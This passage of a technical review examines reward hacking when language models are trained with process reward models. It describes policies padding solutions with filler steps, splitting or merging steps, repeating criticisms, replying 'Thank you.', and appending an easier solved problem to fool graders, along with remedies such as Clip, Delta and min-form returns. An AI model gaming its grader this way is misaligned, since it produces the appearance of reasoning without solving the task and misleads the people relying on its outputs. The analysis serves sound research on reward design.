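If a return of 5 lies ahead, adding a filler step raises the discounted return only if the step scores more than 0.05 at $\gamma = 0.99$, or more than 0.5 at $\gamma = 0.9$. Discounting also limits the return from endless filler to $f/(1-\gamma)$, where $f$ is the score of each filler step. For $f = 0.6$, the limit is 60 at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 6 at $\gamma = 0.9$. With 5 ahead, $\gamma$ would have to be below 0.88 for this filler to lower the return. But at 0.88, an outcome reward of 5 fifty steps ahead counts for only 0.008, so the early steps of a long solution would get almost no credit for a right answer.

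The same reasoning gives the condition for stopping early. If each step carries a penalty of $c$, a step is worth writing only if it raises the expected later return by more than $c$. At $c = 0.1$ and $w = 5$, ten more steps carry a total penalty of 1, so a policy whose chance of success is below 20 per cent gets a higher expected return by stopping.

### A right answer and a padded one

In this example, a model gives two answers to one problem. A right answer earns an outcome reward of 5, and the step scores have a weight of 1. Answer A is right and has four steps, scored 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9. Answer B is wrong and consists entirely of filler steps, each scored 0.6.

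A scores 3.5 for its steps and 5 for the result, 8.5 in all. B scores 0.6 per step and nothing for the result, so its total is 8.4 with 14 steps and 9.0 with 15, which is more than A's. If a training batch contained only A and the 15-step version of B for this problem, RLOO would give A an advantage of 8.5 − 9.0 = −0.5 and B an advantage of +0.5. The update would make the right answer less likely and the wrong one more likely.

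A larger outcome reward only raises the number of steps B needs to overtake A. With an outcome reward of 50, A's total is 53.5, and B exceeds it at 90 steps.

The policy can both solve the problem and pad. If it inserted fifteen of B's filler steps into A without spoiling the answer, it would earn 17.5, more than either answer alone. But summed scores won't necessarily produce a policy that is long-winded but right, because a right answer is worth only about eight filler steps and responses have a maximum length. Near that limit, score per token matters most, so even low-scoring filler can earn more than real steps if it is short enough. Suppose a real step takes 40 tokens and scores 0.9, while a one-word step takes 4 tokens and scores 0.2. In 2,000 tokens, the policy can earn 45 from real steps or 100 from one-word steps.

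The policy also decides where one step ends and the next begins. If it split each of A's steps in two and each half kept the full step's score, A would earn 7 + 5 = 12 with no new content. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026), a training method in which the policy numbers its own steps, lists among its limitations that the policy can split one large step into many small ones to increase the amount of rewarded text. *ScalePRM* (2025) observed such splitting in training and called it step inflation. Its reward used the average step score, so splitting can raise the reward even when scores aren't summed.

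### The experiment by Gao and colleagues

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024), Gao, Xu and colleagues gave an early demonstration of padding in a language model. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, using PPO with a KL coefficient of 0.1. A solution's reward was the sum of its step scores, plus 5 if the answer was right. For each batch, the policy generated eight solutions to each of 1,024 problems.

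The grader was a PRM of the same size, trained on hard labels from the Math-Shepherd procedure, in which a 7-billion-parameter completer generated eight continuations per step.

Before training, the model solved 24.90 per cent of the MATH test problems. Training on the outcome reward alone raised this to 30.58 per cent. With the summed step scores added, accuracy was 11.16 per cent after one epoch, less than half the untrained model's accuracy, and it fell further in later epochs. The number of steps and the length of the responses rose sharply. Cheng and colleagues later found that training on summed step scores collapsed in their runs too.

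One response shows what the policy had learned to write. The problem was to find the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35. The response opens with steps such as "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers" and "Solve", which scored between 0.93 and 0.98 although none of them calculates anything. Much later, it includes steps that are just a single word, "ready" or "nothing", or an emoji. The response had a return of 146.42. Since no step can score more than 1 and a right answer adds only 5, it must have had more than 140 steps.

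The high scores at the start are unsurprising given the labels. If the completer solves the problem 60 per cent of the time after the line "Understand pattern", the chance that at least one of eight continuations succeeds is $1 - 0.4^8$, or more than 99.9 per cent. The line therefore almost always gets the label "correct".

The grader did give the one-word steps low scores, with 0.12 for "Ready" and 0.13 for "nothing". If responses were ranked by their lowest step score, a single step like that would give the whole response a low rank. When the scores are summed, a step that scores 0.12 still adds 0.12 to the reward the policy would have received by stopping. Summing was therefore partly responsible for the collapse, because filler increases the total reward even when the grader scores it low, as long as the score is above zero.

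Gao and colleagues also tried a learned model that scores only the finished answer. Accuracy was 30.57 per cent, almost the same as with the outcome reward alone. They suggest that such a model adds nothing when a program can already check the answer. The model also gives one bounded score per response, so extra steps don't directly raise the reward from it.

### Why simple length penalties fall short

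The obvious fix is to penalize length, and Gao and colleagues tested this on artificial solutions. They padded a correct solution to a problem about sharing baseball cards by adding nonsense steps such as "Step done" at the end, repeating a step from the middle, or repeating the final sentence. They then checked whether each reward rule gave the padded version a higher return than the original.

Summing the step scores gave much higher returns to versions with nonsense steps or a repeated middle step, and so did a length penalty. With enough repetitions, the penalty also favoured repeating the final sentence, as did length normalisation, which divides each step score by the number of steps.

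Gao and colleagues describe their penalty as constant for each step, but their formula subtracts an amount that grows with the step's position $k$:

$$r_k - k\,c$$

At $c = 0.02$, each of B's steps still adds to its score up to the 29th, where the penalty is 0.58. At that length, B scores 17.4 − 8.7 = 8.7. A loses a total of 0.2 and scores 8.3, so B still wins, though its score can no longer grow without limit. A penalty that was the same for every step would have to exceed 0.6 to make B's steps lower its score, and it would then also take more than 0.6 from every sound step.

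Normalisation handles A and B correctly. A's average step score is 0.875 and B's is 0.6, so with the outcome reward A earns 5.875 and B earns 0.6. But normalisation still rewards repeating a step whose score is above the average, because each repeat raises the average. If A's last step appeared ten more times with its score of 0.9, A's average would rise from 0.875 to about 0.893.

### Clip and Delta

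Gao and colleagues proposed two remedies of their own. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each score and replaces anything above zero with zero:

$$r_k^{\text{clip}} = \min(r_k - \eta,\ 0)$$

With $\eta = 0.8$, all four steps of A get 0 and each step of B gets −0.2. A's total reward is then 5.0, and B's, at 15 steps, is −3.0. Each additional filler step lowers B's total further.

The second remedy, Delta, replaces each score by its difference from the next one. For a solution with $K$ steps,

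$$r_k^{\text{delta}} = \begin{cases} r_k - r_{k+1} & \text{if } k < K-1 \\ r_k & \text{if } k = K-1 \\ 0 & \text{if } k = K \end{cases}$$

Delta drops the score of the last step, on the grounds that the outcome reward gives enough guidance there. For A, the new rewards are 0, 0.1, 0.8 and 0. They add up to 0.9, the score of the first step, because the other terms cancel. A's total reward is 5.9. B's rewards are thirteen zeros, then 0.6, then 0, so its total is 0.6 however long it gets.

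One can also apply Clip first and then take differences of the clipped scores:

| Rule | A, 4 steps | B, 15 steps | B, 150 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum | 8.5 | 9.0 | 90.0 |
| Clip ($\eta = 0.8$) | 5.0 | −3.0 | −30.0 |
| Delta | 5.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Clip, then Delta | 5.0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The cancellation also changes how much credit each step gets. Gao and colleagues prove that under Delta, the return-to-go of every step before the last is its own score plus the outcome reward. For A, the returns are 5.9, 5.9, 5.8 and 5. With plain addition they are 8.5, 7.6, 6.7 and 5.9, which favours the early steps.

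Some incentive to pad survives in these credits, even though the total is bounded. After its third step, A can finish, and the finishing step gets a credit of 5. It can also insert a filler step with a score of 0.6 and finish afterwards, in which case the filler gets a credit of 5.6. Delta does subtract the 0.6, but from the reward of the step before the filler, where it doesn't count against the decision to write filler. With Clip applied first, the filler's credit is 4.8 and finishing is the better choice, which may be one reason the combination did best in training. (Whether Delta leaves the optimal policy unchanged is a matter for the theory of reward shaping, which a later section covers.)

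The table gives the MATH accuracy of Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct under each rule. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, while sampling draws tokens according to their probabilities.

| Reward | Greedy (%) | Sampling (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 24.90 | 16.79 |
| Outcome reward only | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| + summed step scores, epoch 1 | 11.16 | 14.68 |
| + normalised step scores, epoch 2 | 29.66 | 27.14 |
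| + normalised step scores, epoch 5 | 12.36 | 12.84 |
| + Clip | 30.30 | 28.40 |
| + Delta | 30.68 | 27.96 |
| + Clip, then Delta | 31.44 | 28.20 |

The normalised scores follow DeepSeek's GRPO work, which subtracts the mean from each step score and divides by the standard deviation. An average step then scores zero, so a step with an above-average score still adds to the return. The rescaling delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. Accuracy held for two epochs and fell sharply from the third.

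Clip and Delta both prevented the collapse, but their benefit beyond that is small. Together they beat the outcome reward alone by 0.86 points in greedy decoding, or about 43 problems in a test set of 5,000, and Gao and colleagues do not report how much the results varied across repeated runs. In the same study, sampling eight solutions per problem instead of one had a larger effect, raising greedy accuracy with the outcome reward alone from 29.12 to 30.58 per cent.

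Results for five other models give a better idea of how much the step scores helped. All the figures are MATH accuracy in per cent:

| Model | Greedy, before training | Greedy, outcome only | Greedy, with Clip and Delta | Sampling, outcome only | Sampling, with Clip and Delta |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 24.90 | 30.58 | 31.44 | 27.05 | 28.20 |
| Qwen2-Math-1.5B | 69.98 | 70.26 | 70.94 | 66.29 | 68.13 |
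| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 76.00 | 76.34 | 76.78 | 74.22 | 74.63 |
| Qwen2-7B | 57.54 | 60.14 | 60.54 | 56.39 | 58.17 |
| Qwen2-Math-7B | 75.30 | 76.42 | 76.00 | 73.12 | 74.09 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 83.30 | 83.16 | 83.38 | 79.95 | 81.22 |

On average, adding the step scores raised greedy accuracy by about 0.4 points and sampling accuracy by about 1.2. The sampling gain appeared in all six models, which makes it more convincing than a gain in any one of them. The share of problems that a model solved at least once in sixteen tries hardly changed. For Qwen2-7B, it was 83.40 per cent without step scores and 83.22 with them. So the step scores seem to have made the models more reliable on problems they could already solve, without helping them solve many new ones.

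### What Clip does to length

Clip removes the incentive to pad by giving zero reward to steps at or above the threshold and a negative reward to steps below it. Adding steps can therefore increase the total reward only by making a correct answer more likely.

This can push the policy towards giving up on hard problems. Suppose a proper attempt takes 30 steps, ten of which score 0.6, and succeeds 30 per cent of the time. With $\eta = 0.8$, the ten steps incur a total penalty of 2.0 and the expected outcome reward is 1.5, so the expected total is −0.5. A one-line guess that scores 0.4 incurs a penalty of 0.4. If it's right 2 per cent of the time, its expected outcome reward is 0.1 and its expected total is −0.3, so the policy gets more reward by guessing. The risk is greater when the grader gives low scores to sound steps in hard problems. Graders trained on Monte Carlo labels, which Gao and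 colleagues used, tend to do this.

Meanwhile, Clip doesn't penalize vague steps with high scores. "Understand pattern", at 0.98, gets a reward of zero, so the policy has no reason to remove it. A lower threshold would penalize fewer sound steps but let more filler through. At $\eta = 0.5$, for example, answer B could run to any length without a penalty. Gao and colleagues say that a suitable threshold gives most steps a reward of zero, but they don't report the value they used.

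Taking differences after clipping limits the damage because the penalties no longer build up. In the 30-step attempt, each weak step would lose only its own 0.2 of credit, without the penalties for all the weak steps after it. With an outcome reward of 5, continuing through such a step is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by more than 4 percentage points over stopping there.

A fixed penalty per step rewards the policy for writing fewer steps, and a baseline can act as such a penalty. In one variant, Cheng and colleagues subtracted the average step score of the other responses from each step's score, so a response with more steps lost more. The policy ended up writing its whole solution as one very long step.

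Penalties are safer when they apply only to known kinds of filler. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) trains agents that issue commands, and part of their reward depends on a language-model judge. One of the judge's criteria is repeated attempts to fix a problem, which an agent could satisfy by running the same test command several times. Programmed checks therefore give −1 to any step that matches a known pattern, such as consecutive repetition or a command that does nothing, and 0 to any other step. As with Clip, taking more steps can't increase this part of the reward, but these checks don't penalize a difficult step just because a grader is unsure about it. They do miss any filler that their designers didn't foresee.

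Another approach is to pay only for new progress. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) measures $\ell_k$, the log-probability that the model gives to the correct answer after step $k$, and rewards a step only if it beats the best value so far:

$$r_k = \max\big(0,\ \ell_k - \max_{j<k} \ell_j\big)$$

The rewards add up to the best value reached minus the starting value $\ell_0$, however many steps the response has. A step that repeats what is already there earns nothing. The comparison with the best earlier value matters because if the rule rewarded every rise over the previous step and ignored the falls, the policy could earn unlimited reward by repeatedly making the correct answer look less likely and then more likely. Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle agent earned reward in a similar way by riding in circles.

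### Repetition without a sum

Padding can raise a model's reward even when the reward is not a sum of step scores, as long as extra material is not penalised. Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy Is Enough*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer chemistry questions by calling tools such as property calculators. One version of the reward was recall, the share of the necessary calls that the model made. An unnecessary call could not lower this reward, and any extra call might turn out to be necessary. After 100 training steps, the model made an average of 18.33 calls per question, compared with the 3.15 needed. Half of the calls were repeats, and in 97 per cent of cases the model used up its budget without giving an answer.

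Switching from recall to F1, which also counts the share of calls that were necessary, eliminated this problem. The model then made 3.06 calls per question and always finished. But a program can compute that share only because each chemistry question comes with a list of the right calls. Mathematical solutions have no such list for their steps, so graders have to estimate whether a step is good.

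Developers can also reward intermediate steps only when the final result is right. *OpenReward* (2025), which trains models to judge long pieces of work using tools, rewards tool use only if the final judgement is correct. The models searched too much without this condition, and too little when tool use earned no reward at all. In the earlier example, the condition would reduce B's return to zero at any length. It would not stop the policy from padding A, because the extra steps in a right answer would still earn their scores.

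Repetition can get past both a condition of this kind and a cap on the step reward. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, trained a critic, a model that compares two responses, writes criticisms of them and names the better one. A critic has an even chance of guessing correctly, so it can name the better response for bad reasons. The team therefore added a process reward for criticisms that resembled those of human reviewers. Another language model extracted the main points from both sets and computed an F1 score for how well they matched. A correct choice earned 1, plus a fixed bonus of at most 1 if the F1 score was above 0.5. A wrong choice earned nothing.

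In long training runs, the critic began to repeat the same criticism. Its responses became extremely long, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward for naming the better response fell. The cap prevented each repetition from earning a separate bonus, so repetition must have raised the similarity score itself.

Wang and colleagues don't explain how, but double counting would be enough. Suppose the human reviewer made two points and the critic made three, one of which matched. The critic covered half of the human's points, and a third of its own points matched, so its F1 is 0.4 and it gets no bonus. If the critic just repeats the matching point four more times and the language model counts every copy, five of the critic's seven points match. Its F1 rises to 0.59 and it gets the bonus.

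An earlier version of the reward used recall alone, and the critic wrote more and more criticisms, just as the chemistry model had made more and more calls. F1 should have discouraged this, but only if the points were counted correctly. The team changed the comparison instructions so that the language model first checks whether the critic has repeated an argument.

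## Scoring by the worst step or by the average

Adding up step scores lets several good steps make up for a bad one. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes this as a structural bias of the textbook return. In mathematics, one false step can ruin an answer however many sound steps surround it. Developers can instead score a response by its worst step or by its average step. Neither score grows automatically with the number of steps, but models have exploited each in different ways.

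### Credit by the worst step

People who use graders to rank finished answers often go by the lowest step score. Cheng and colleagues reasoned that training should maximise the same quantity:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[\min(r_1, \dots, r_n)\big]$$

They call their method PURE, and the Cheng and colleagues paper appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. If $w$ is the position of the worst step, the return of step $t$ is

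$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score, because the earlier steps led the policy to that step. The later steps get zero because they didn't lower the minimum score.

The grader in these experiments gives negative scores to steps that it judges wrong. Suppose a response has three steps, with scores of 0.9, −0.6 and 0.4:

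| Step | Score | Sum-form return | Min-form return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.6 |
| 2 | −0.6 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

If we ignore the baseline, the sum makes steps 1 and 3 more likely, even though step 3 builds on a wrong result. The minimum makes steps 1 and 2 less likely and no step more likely. Step 1 was sound, but it is penalized as much as the error in step 2, as it would be under an outcome reward.

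Training code normally adds up rewards, and Cheng and colleagues wanted to leave that part unchanged. They therefore transform the scores before the code adds them:

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

The fraction is a softmax, which gives positive weights that add up to 1, with the largest weight on the lowest score. As the temperature $T$ approaches zero, the worst step keeps its full score and the scores of the other steps go to zero. The ordinary sum from step $t$ onwards then equals the min-form return.

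The main experiments used $T = 0.1$. At that temperature, the second step in the example keeps a reward of −0.59997 and the other two have rewards below 0.0001, so the returns are almost exactly −0.6, −0.6 and 0. At $T = 1$, the rewards are 0.13, −0.38 and 0.09, and the returns are −0.16, −0.28 and 0.09, so the step after the error would again become more likely.

Cheng and colleagues compared three temperatures in runs of 230 steps. A temperature of 0.1 did best, with an average score of 45.6 per cent on five benchmarks, against 42.8 for both 0.01 and 1. The evidence is thin, because four problems from two small competition sets account for most of the gap between 0.01 and 0.1. The scores listed for 0.1 also match those of a different run in the main results on every benchmark, so one of the two may be mislabelled.

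The min-form return has a flaw when every score is positive, because it can give a step more credit for a lower score. If the scores are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8, the second step is the worst and the third gets a return of 0. If the third step scored 0.5 instead, it would be the worst and its return would be 0.5. At $T = 0.1$ the difference is smaller, but the third step still gets a higher return for scoring 0.5 (0.36) than for scoring 0.8 (0.09).

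The baseline lemma offers a repair. Let $m_t$ be the lowest score before step $t$. It depends only on text already written, so one can subtract it from the minimum of the whole response without changing the expected gradient:

$$\min(r_1, \dots, r_n) - m_t = \min\big(0,\ \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) - m_t\big)$$

The third step would then get 0 for a score of 0.8 and −0.1 for a score of 0.5. The flaw may do little harm in practice, because the original rule gives the right sign when the worst score is negative, which is the case that matters most.

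### What happened in the PURE experiments

One nine-step response from training shows why the choice of rule matters. The first three steps plan a solution to a problem about complex numbers, and the other six try to carry it out. The grader gave the planning steps 0.97, 0.75 and 0.99, and the solution steps 0.90, −0.53, 0.70, −0.70, −0.22 and −0.32.

When the scores are summed, the three planning steps have returns of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while all six solution steps have negative returns, including the two that scored well. Stopping after the plan would have earned 2.71, more than the 2.54 for the full response. With the transformed scores, even at $T = 1$, all nine returns are negative, and the fifth step, which contains the first error, has the lowest return.

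Cheng and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 MATH problems of medium to high difficulty. For each problem, the policy wrote eight responses of up to 8,192 tokens, and a double line break marked the end of each step. One version of the reward used only checked answers, giving 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Another used only step scores. A mixed version used step scores for all problems and also checked the answers to a randomly chosen tenth of them.

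The sum-form runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at training step 25, both with step scores alone and with the mixed reward. By step 80 their average benchmark scores had fallen to about 30, below the untrained model's 39.5. The checked answers probably helped little because their reward was much smaller than the summed step scores. The scores for nine good steps can total about 8, while a right answer added 1, and only on a tenth of the problems.

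The min-form runs stayed stable for more than 200 steps. Their average accuracies on five mathematics benchmarks, in per cent, were:

| Model | Before training | Checked answers only | Step scores only | Mixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

Runs trained on step scores alone did about as well as runs trained on checked answers, without ever using the known answers. On a set of 500 MATH problems, runs that used step scores reached a given accuracy in about 30 per cent of the training steps that checked answers required.

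The mixed reward gave the best results for all three models, but in the best-known result, an average of 53.3 against 48.3, most of the gain comes from one small benchmark. On AMC23, which has 40 competition problems, the mixed run scored 82.5 per cent and the run with checked answers 60.0, a difference of nine problems. On the other four benchmarks the averages were 46.0 and 45.3. The other two models are better evidence for mixing because they still gain about 3.5 points without AMC23. All the figures come from the best checkpoint saved during each run, which tends to inflate results on small test sets.

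The min-form run also failed eventually when the grader was the only source of reward. At about training step 270, the share of correct answers fell sharply while the reward from step scores kept rising. The team recorded the share of correct answers but didn't use it for training. The same thing happened in every experiment that relied on step scores alone.

### Planning, one giant step and "Thank you."

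Cheng and colleagues describe three ways their policies gained reward without solving problems. The first was to plan without calculating. Asked to compute a sum of three trigonometric terms, one policy wrote seven headed steps about identities to apply. The last step was to add up the results to get the final value, but the policy had not calculated any.

Summing encourages this because it increases the gap between steps that score well and steps that might be wrong. Taking the minimum caps the reward for planning but doesn't make an attempt necessary. If the three planning steps above were the whole response, its minimum would be 0.75. Suppose a full attempt has a minimum of 0.9 when it succeeds and −0.7 when it fails. The attempt then gets a higher average reward than planning alone only if the policy succeeds more than about 91 per cent of the time.

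The second failure, the single very long step mentioned in the previous section, came from a baseline that subtracted the other responses' average reward per step once for every step. Suppose the others earn a total of 0.6 in three steps, or 0.2 per step. A response that also earns 0.6 then has the following advantage at its first step:

| Number of steps | Total reward | Total baseline | Advantage |
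| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | +0.4 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | −0.6 |

Three responses of equal quality get different advantages because they have different numbers of line breaks. As long as the average is positive, the policy gains by leaving breaks out, and it learned to do so. In one such response, it worked through a triangle problem at length without any double line breaks, so the grader gave the entire text one score. Cheng and colleagues solved this by computing the baseline over token positions and dividing by the maximum response length, which is the same for every response.

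The third failure was the empty or irrelevant reply, such as "Thank you.", which an earlier section traced to graders that process text from left to right. It was the most common failure in the runs with step scores alone. Scoring by the minimum also encourages such replies, because an extra step can never raise the minimum and may lower it. A single harmless sentence is therefore less likely to score badly than a long solution. Suppose each step of a solution has a 95 per cent chance of scoring 0.9 and a 5 per cent chance of scoring −0.5. The expected minimum is 0.76 for two steps and 0.34 for ten.

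Checking a tenth of the answers prevented this for the length of the experiments, but a comparison of average rewards doesn't explain why a tenth was enough. Suppose the policy solves 60 per cent of problems, and its minimum score is 0.9 when it succeeds and −0.5 when it fails. An attempt then earns an average of 0.34 from the grader and 0.06 from the checked answers. A reply of "Thank you." still earns more if the grader gives it 0.9. The checked answers may have kept such replies rare enough that training never reinforced them, in which case a longer run or a heavier weight on the step scores could still reinforce them.

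### A collapse within five updates

When Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the mixed reward with the step scores doubled, the run did go wrong, though in a different way. It looked healthy for 360 training steps. During that time, the wrong answers were longer and more repetitive than the right ones, but this did no visible damage.

At step 361, the first long and highly repetitive responses appeared among those the checker marked correct. By step 365, accuracy and reward had dropped sharply. Each training step made one update to the model, so the policy went from its first rewarded repetition to collapse in fewer than five updates. The checker missed the repetition because it tests only the final answer, and the grader missed it because its training data contained no such pattern.

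One likely reason for the speed is that a long repetitive response counts as hundreds of examples of repeating. If the response has a positive advantage, the update raises the probability of every repeated line in it. Before step 361, all such responses were wrong, so they usually received negative advantages.

Cheng and colleagues tried to stop the collapse by giving these responses 0 instead of 1. They detected repetition by checking whether stretches of the text began identically. This helped little, because the policy learned to repeat itself in near-synonyms, which this check missed. The timing makes repetitive right answers a plausible cause of the collapse, but the experiment doesn't prove it, because removing the reward for the detectable ones didn't prevent the collapse.

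### Average scores and final verdicts

With an average, one low score doesn't decide the value of the response, as it does with a minimum. *ScalePRM* tested an average alongside three other designs, using a grader that writes out its assessment. To make the grader's training data, a larger model checked each solution sixteen times without seeing the correct answer, and a majority vote decided each step's label. The version of the grader used in most of the reinforcement learning explains its judgement of each step, marks the step correct or incorrect, and ends with a verdict on the whole solution. Its F1 on ProcessBench was 65.7.

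The policy was Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The team first fine-tuned it to put each step and the final answer in labelled tags, then trained it with GRPO on 17,000 problems, with sixteen responses to each. In the simplest design, the reward was the verdict $y$ alone, 1 for "right" and 0 for "wrong". The second design added the share of steps that the grader marked correct, $k$ out of $n$:

$$R = 0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y$$

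A third design, Selective Advantage, kept the verdict's advantage only on steps that seemed to deserve it and gave the others 0. If a response had an advantage of −1, only the steps marked incorrect kept it. If the advantage was +1, only the steps marked correct did. The fourth, Global Step-Reward, combined the verdict's advantage, weighted 0.8, with an advantage computed from step scores, weighted 0.2.

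The table gives average accuracy on MATH-500 and two years of the AIME competition, and the exploit that appeared under each design when its safeguards were missing:

| Design | Accuracy (%) | Exploit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verdict only | 41.1 | Appending a solved problem |
| Share of correct steps plus verdict | Lowest of the four | Splitting steps |
| Selective Advantage | 44.0 | Splitting steps |
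| Global Step-Reward | 41.2 | Merging all steps into one |

Training on checked answers reached 38.0 per cent on the same measure. Across six benchmarks, the verdict-only design scored 47.4 and training on checked answers scored 43.9. In these runs, a grader trained without known answers produced better results than checking against known answers. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so small differences between designs are unreliable.

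The step judgements seem to have helped mainly by improving the verdict. When the reward used only the verdict, the policy reached 41.1 per cent with the grader that wrote out its reasons, 34.0 with one that marked the steps without explanation, and 33.5 with one that gave only a verdict. Including the share of correct steps in the reward made the result worse.

#### Splitting

Suppose a wrong solution has four steps and the grader marks one of them incorrect. Its reward is 0.4 × 3/4 = 0.30. If the policy splits the three sound steps into nineteen smaller ones without changing the mathematics, the grader marks one step in twenty incorrect. The solution is still judged wrong, but its reward rises to 0.4 × 19/20 = 0.38.

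GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so a gain of 0.08 can produce as large an advantage as a correct solution, even though a right verdict is worth 0.6. Suppose all sixteen responses to a hard problem are wrong, fifteen with a reward of 0.30 and one with 0.38. The mean is 0.305 and the standard deviation 0.019, so the split response has an advantage of +3.87. A single right answer among fifteen wrong ones would get the same advantage if the reward came only from checking the final answer. On problems that the policy never solves, the rewards differ only in the share of correct steps.

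During training, the reward and the average number of steps per solution rose together. *ScalePRM* shows two solutions to a problem about the number bases in which 17 divides 97. At training step 80, the policy solved it in 19 steps. At training step 270, it took 39. The later solution used nine steps to convert two numbers to base 10, where the earlier one used two. Both solutions reach the right answer, 70. If the grader approved every step of both, the extra steps did not raise the reward here, but they would have reduced the penalty for any step it marked incorrect.

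The average is better than the sum in one respect, because splitting steps cannot raise a wrong solution's reward above a right one's. A wrong verdict gets at most 0.4 and a right one at least 0.6. Giving the share only when the result is right, as discussed in the previous section, would reduce both 0.30 and 0.38 to zero. Liu and colleagues list a method of this kind for code generation, Posterior-GRPO, in which a process reward counts only if the code passes its tests.

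Selective Advantage made the number of steps grow even more. As solutions got longer, the grader found fewer of their errors, so nearly every step in a solution with a positive advantage kept the full advantage, including the unnecessary steps. Under the same formula, nearly every step in a failed solution got zero, so the policy was penalized little for writing long, wrong solutions.

#### Merging

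Global Step-Reward led to the opposite behaviour. It gives each correct step $+1/K$ and each incorrect one $-1/K$, where $K$ is the number of steps in the response. It then normalizes these rewards by subtracting their mean over all steps of all responses and dividing by their standard deviation. For each step, it adds up the normalized rewards from that step to the end of the response.

Suppose two solutions are correct, one written as four steps and the other as a single step. Each of the four steps gets a reward of 0.25, and the single step gets 1. The mean of these five rewards is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the normalised values are −0.5 for each of the four steps and +2 for the single step. The sums from the first step are −2 for the four-step solution and +2 for the one-step solution. The update therefore makes the four-step solution less likely and the one-step solution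 more likely because they are divided into different numbers of steps.

The baseline that led Cheng and colleagues' policy to write one giant step has the same fault. Both rules subtract an average once per step, so a response with more steps loses more. In the *ScalePRM* run, the policy put whole solutions inside a single pair of step tags. The grader still tried to identify several steps in the text, but it usually marked the first one correct, so the reward stayed high.

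#### Appending a solved problem

The third exploit needed no step scores. When the verdict was the only reward and nothing checked the format, the policy attempted the given problem and then added an easier one that it could solve. The grader judged the response as a whole and gave it full marks.

In one example, a word problem about a walk had the answer 204. The policy answered 2.5, then correctly multiplied a small matrix by −1/2, repeated the multiplication, and received a reward of 1.0. Within 50 to 100 training steps, the two graders that judged steps were giving everything the maximum reward, and benchmark accuracy had fallen close to zero. The verdict-only grader worked until about training step 400, then failed suddenly.

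The remedy was a set of simple rules that a program can check. A response gets zero unless it contains exactly one answer tag and one boxed result, with nothing after the answer. The rules worked in these runs, but they block only one known trick and don't improve the grader's judgement.

### The policy decides where steps begin and end

Splitting and merging are possible because the policy writes the marks that divide its own text into steps. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) defines a process reward model as a function that takes a response and returns a list of pieces with a reward for each. Under this definition, an outcome reward is the special case with a single piece. A policy that merges its steps into one therefore turns a step grader into something close to an outcome grader, and the developer loses the detail that the grader was meant to provide.

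Models of a different design show the problem in its plainest form. Jiang, Qiu and Huang (2026), in *Break the Block*, trained a diffusion language model, which writes a block of text by filling in many masked words at once. Normally all blocks have the same size. Here the model wrote a marker to end each block, so that a block could match a step of reasoning, and one part of the reward depended on the number of blocks $K$:

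$$R_{\text{ind}} = \min\left(1,\ \frac{\log(K+1)}{\log(K_{\text{target}}+1)}\right)$$

With no limit on $K$, the model could raise its reward by writing more markers. Jiang and colleagues give an example in which it put markers between single words and numbers. They set the target at 10, beyond which extra blocks add no reward. The incentive remains below the target, since a solution that needs two steps gets 0.46 and the same solution cut into ten gets 1. When they rewarded only the number of valid blocks, accuracy on MATH-500 was 33.8 per cent, slightly below the 34.2 per cent of a model with fixed blocks, so more blocks did not mean better reasoning.

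A reward for the number of steps doesn't always lead to padding. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined a policy trained with a bonus for writing at least three lines of reasoning. On 1,319 grade-school problems, it wrote 6.13 lines on average. Right answers averaged 6.47 lines and wrong ones 5.51, and a larger share of the lines in right answers contained arithmetic. Empty padding is unlikely to produce that pattern. But lines beyond the third added nothing to the bonus, so the result is only weak evidence about rewards that keep growing with the number of steps.

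Step marks can also disappear for reasons that are hard to identify. In *ExpRL*, Xiang, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on problems that it could not solve in 64 attempts. A judge compared each partial solution with a reference solution hidden from the policy and gave it a score $s_t$ between 0 and 1. The advantage of each part after the first was the change it made to the score, $s_t - s_{t-1}$. The first part had no earlier score, so its advantage was its own score minus $s_T$, the score of the full solution. They divided the text at heading marks because 98.3 per cent of the original model's responses contained at least one. After training, many responses had one mark or none.

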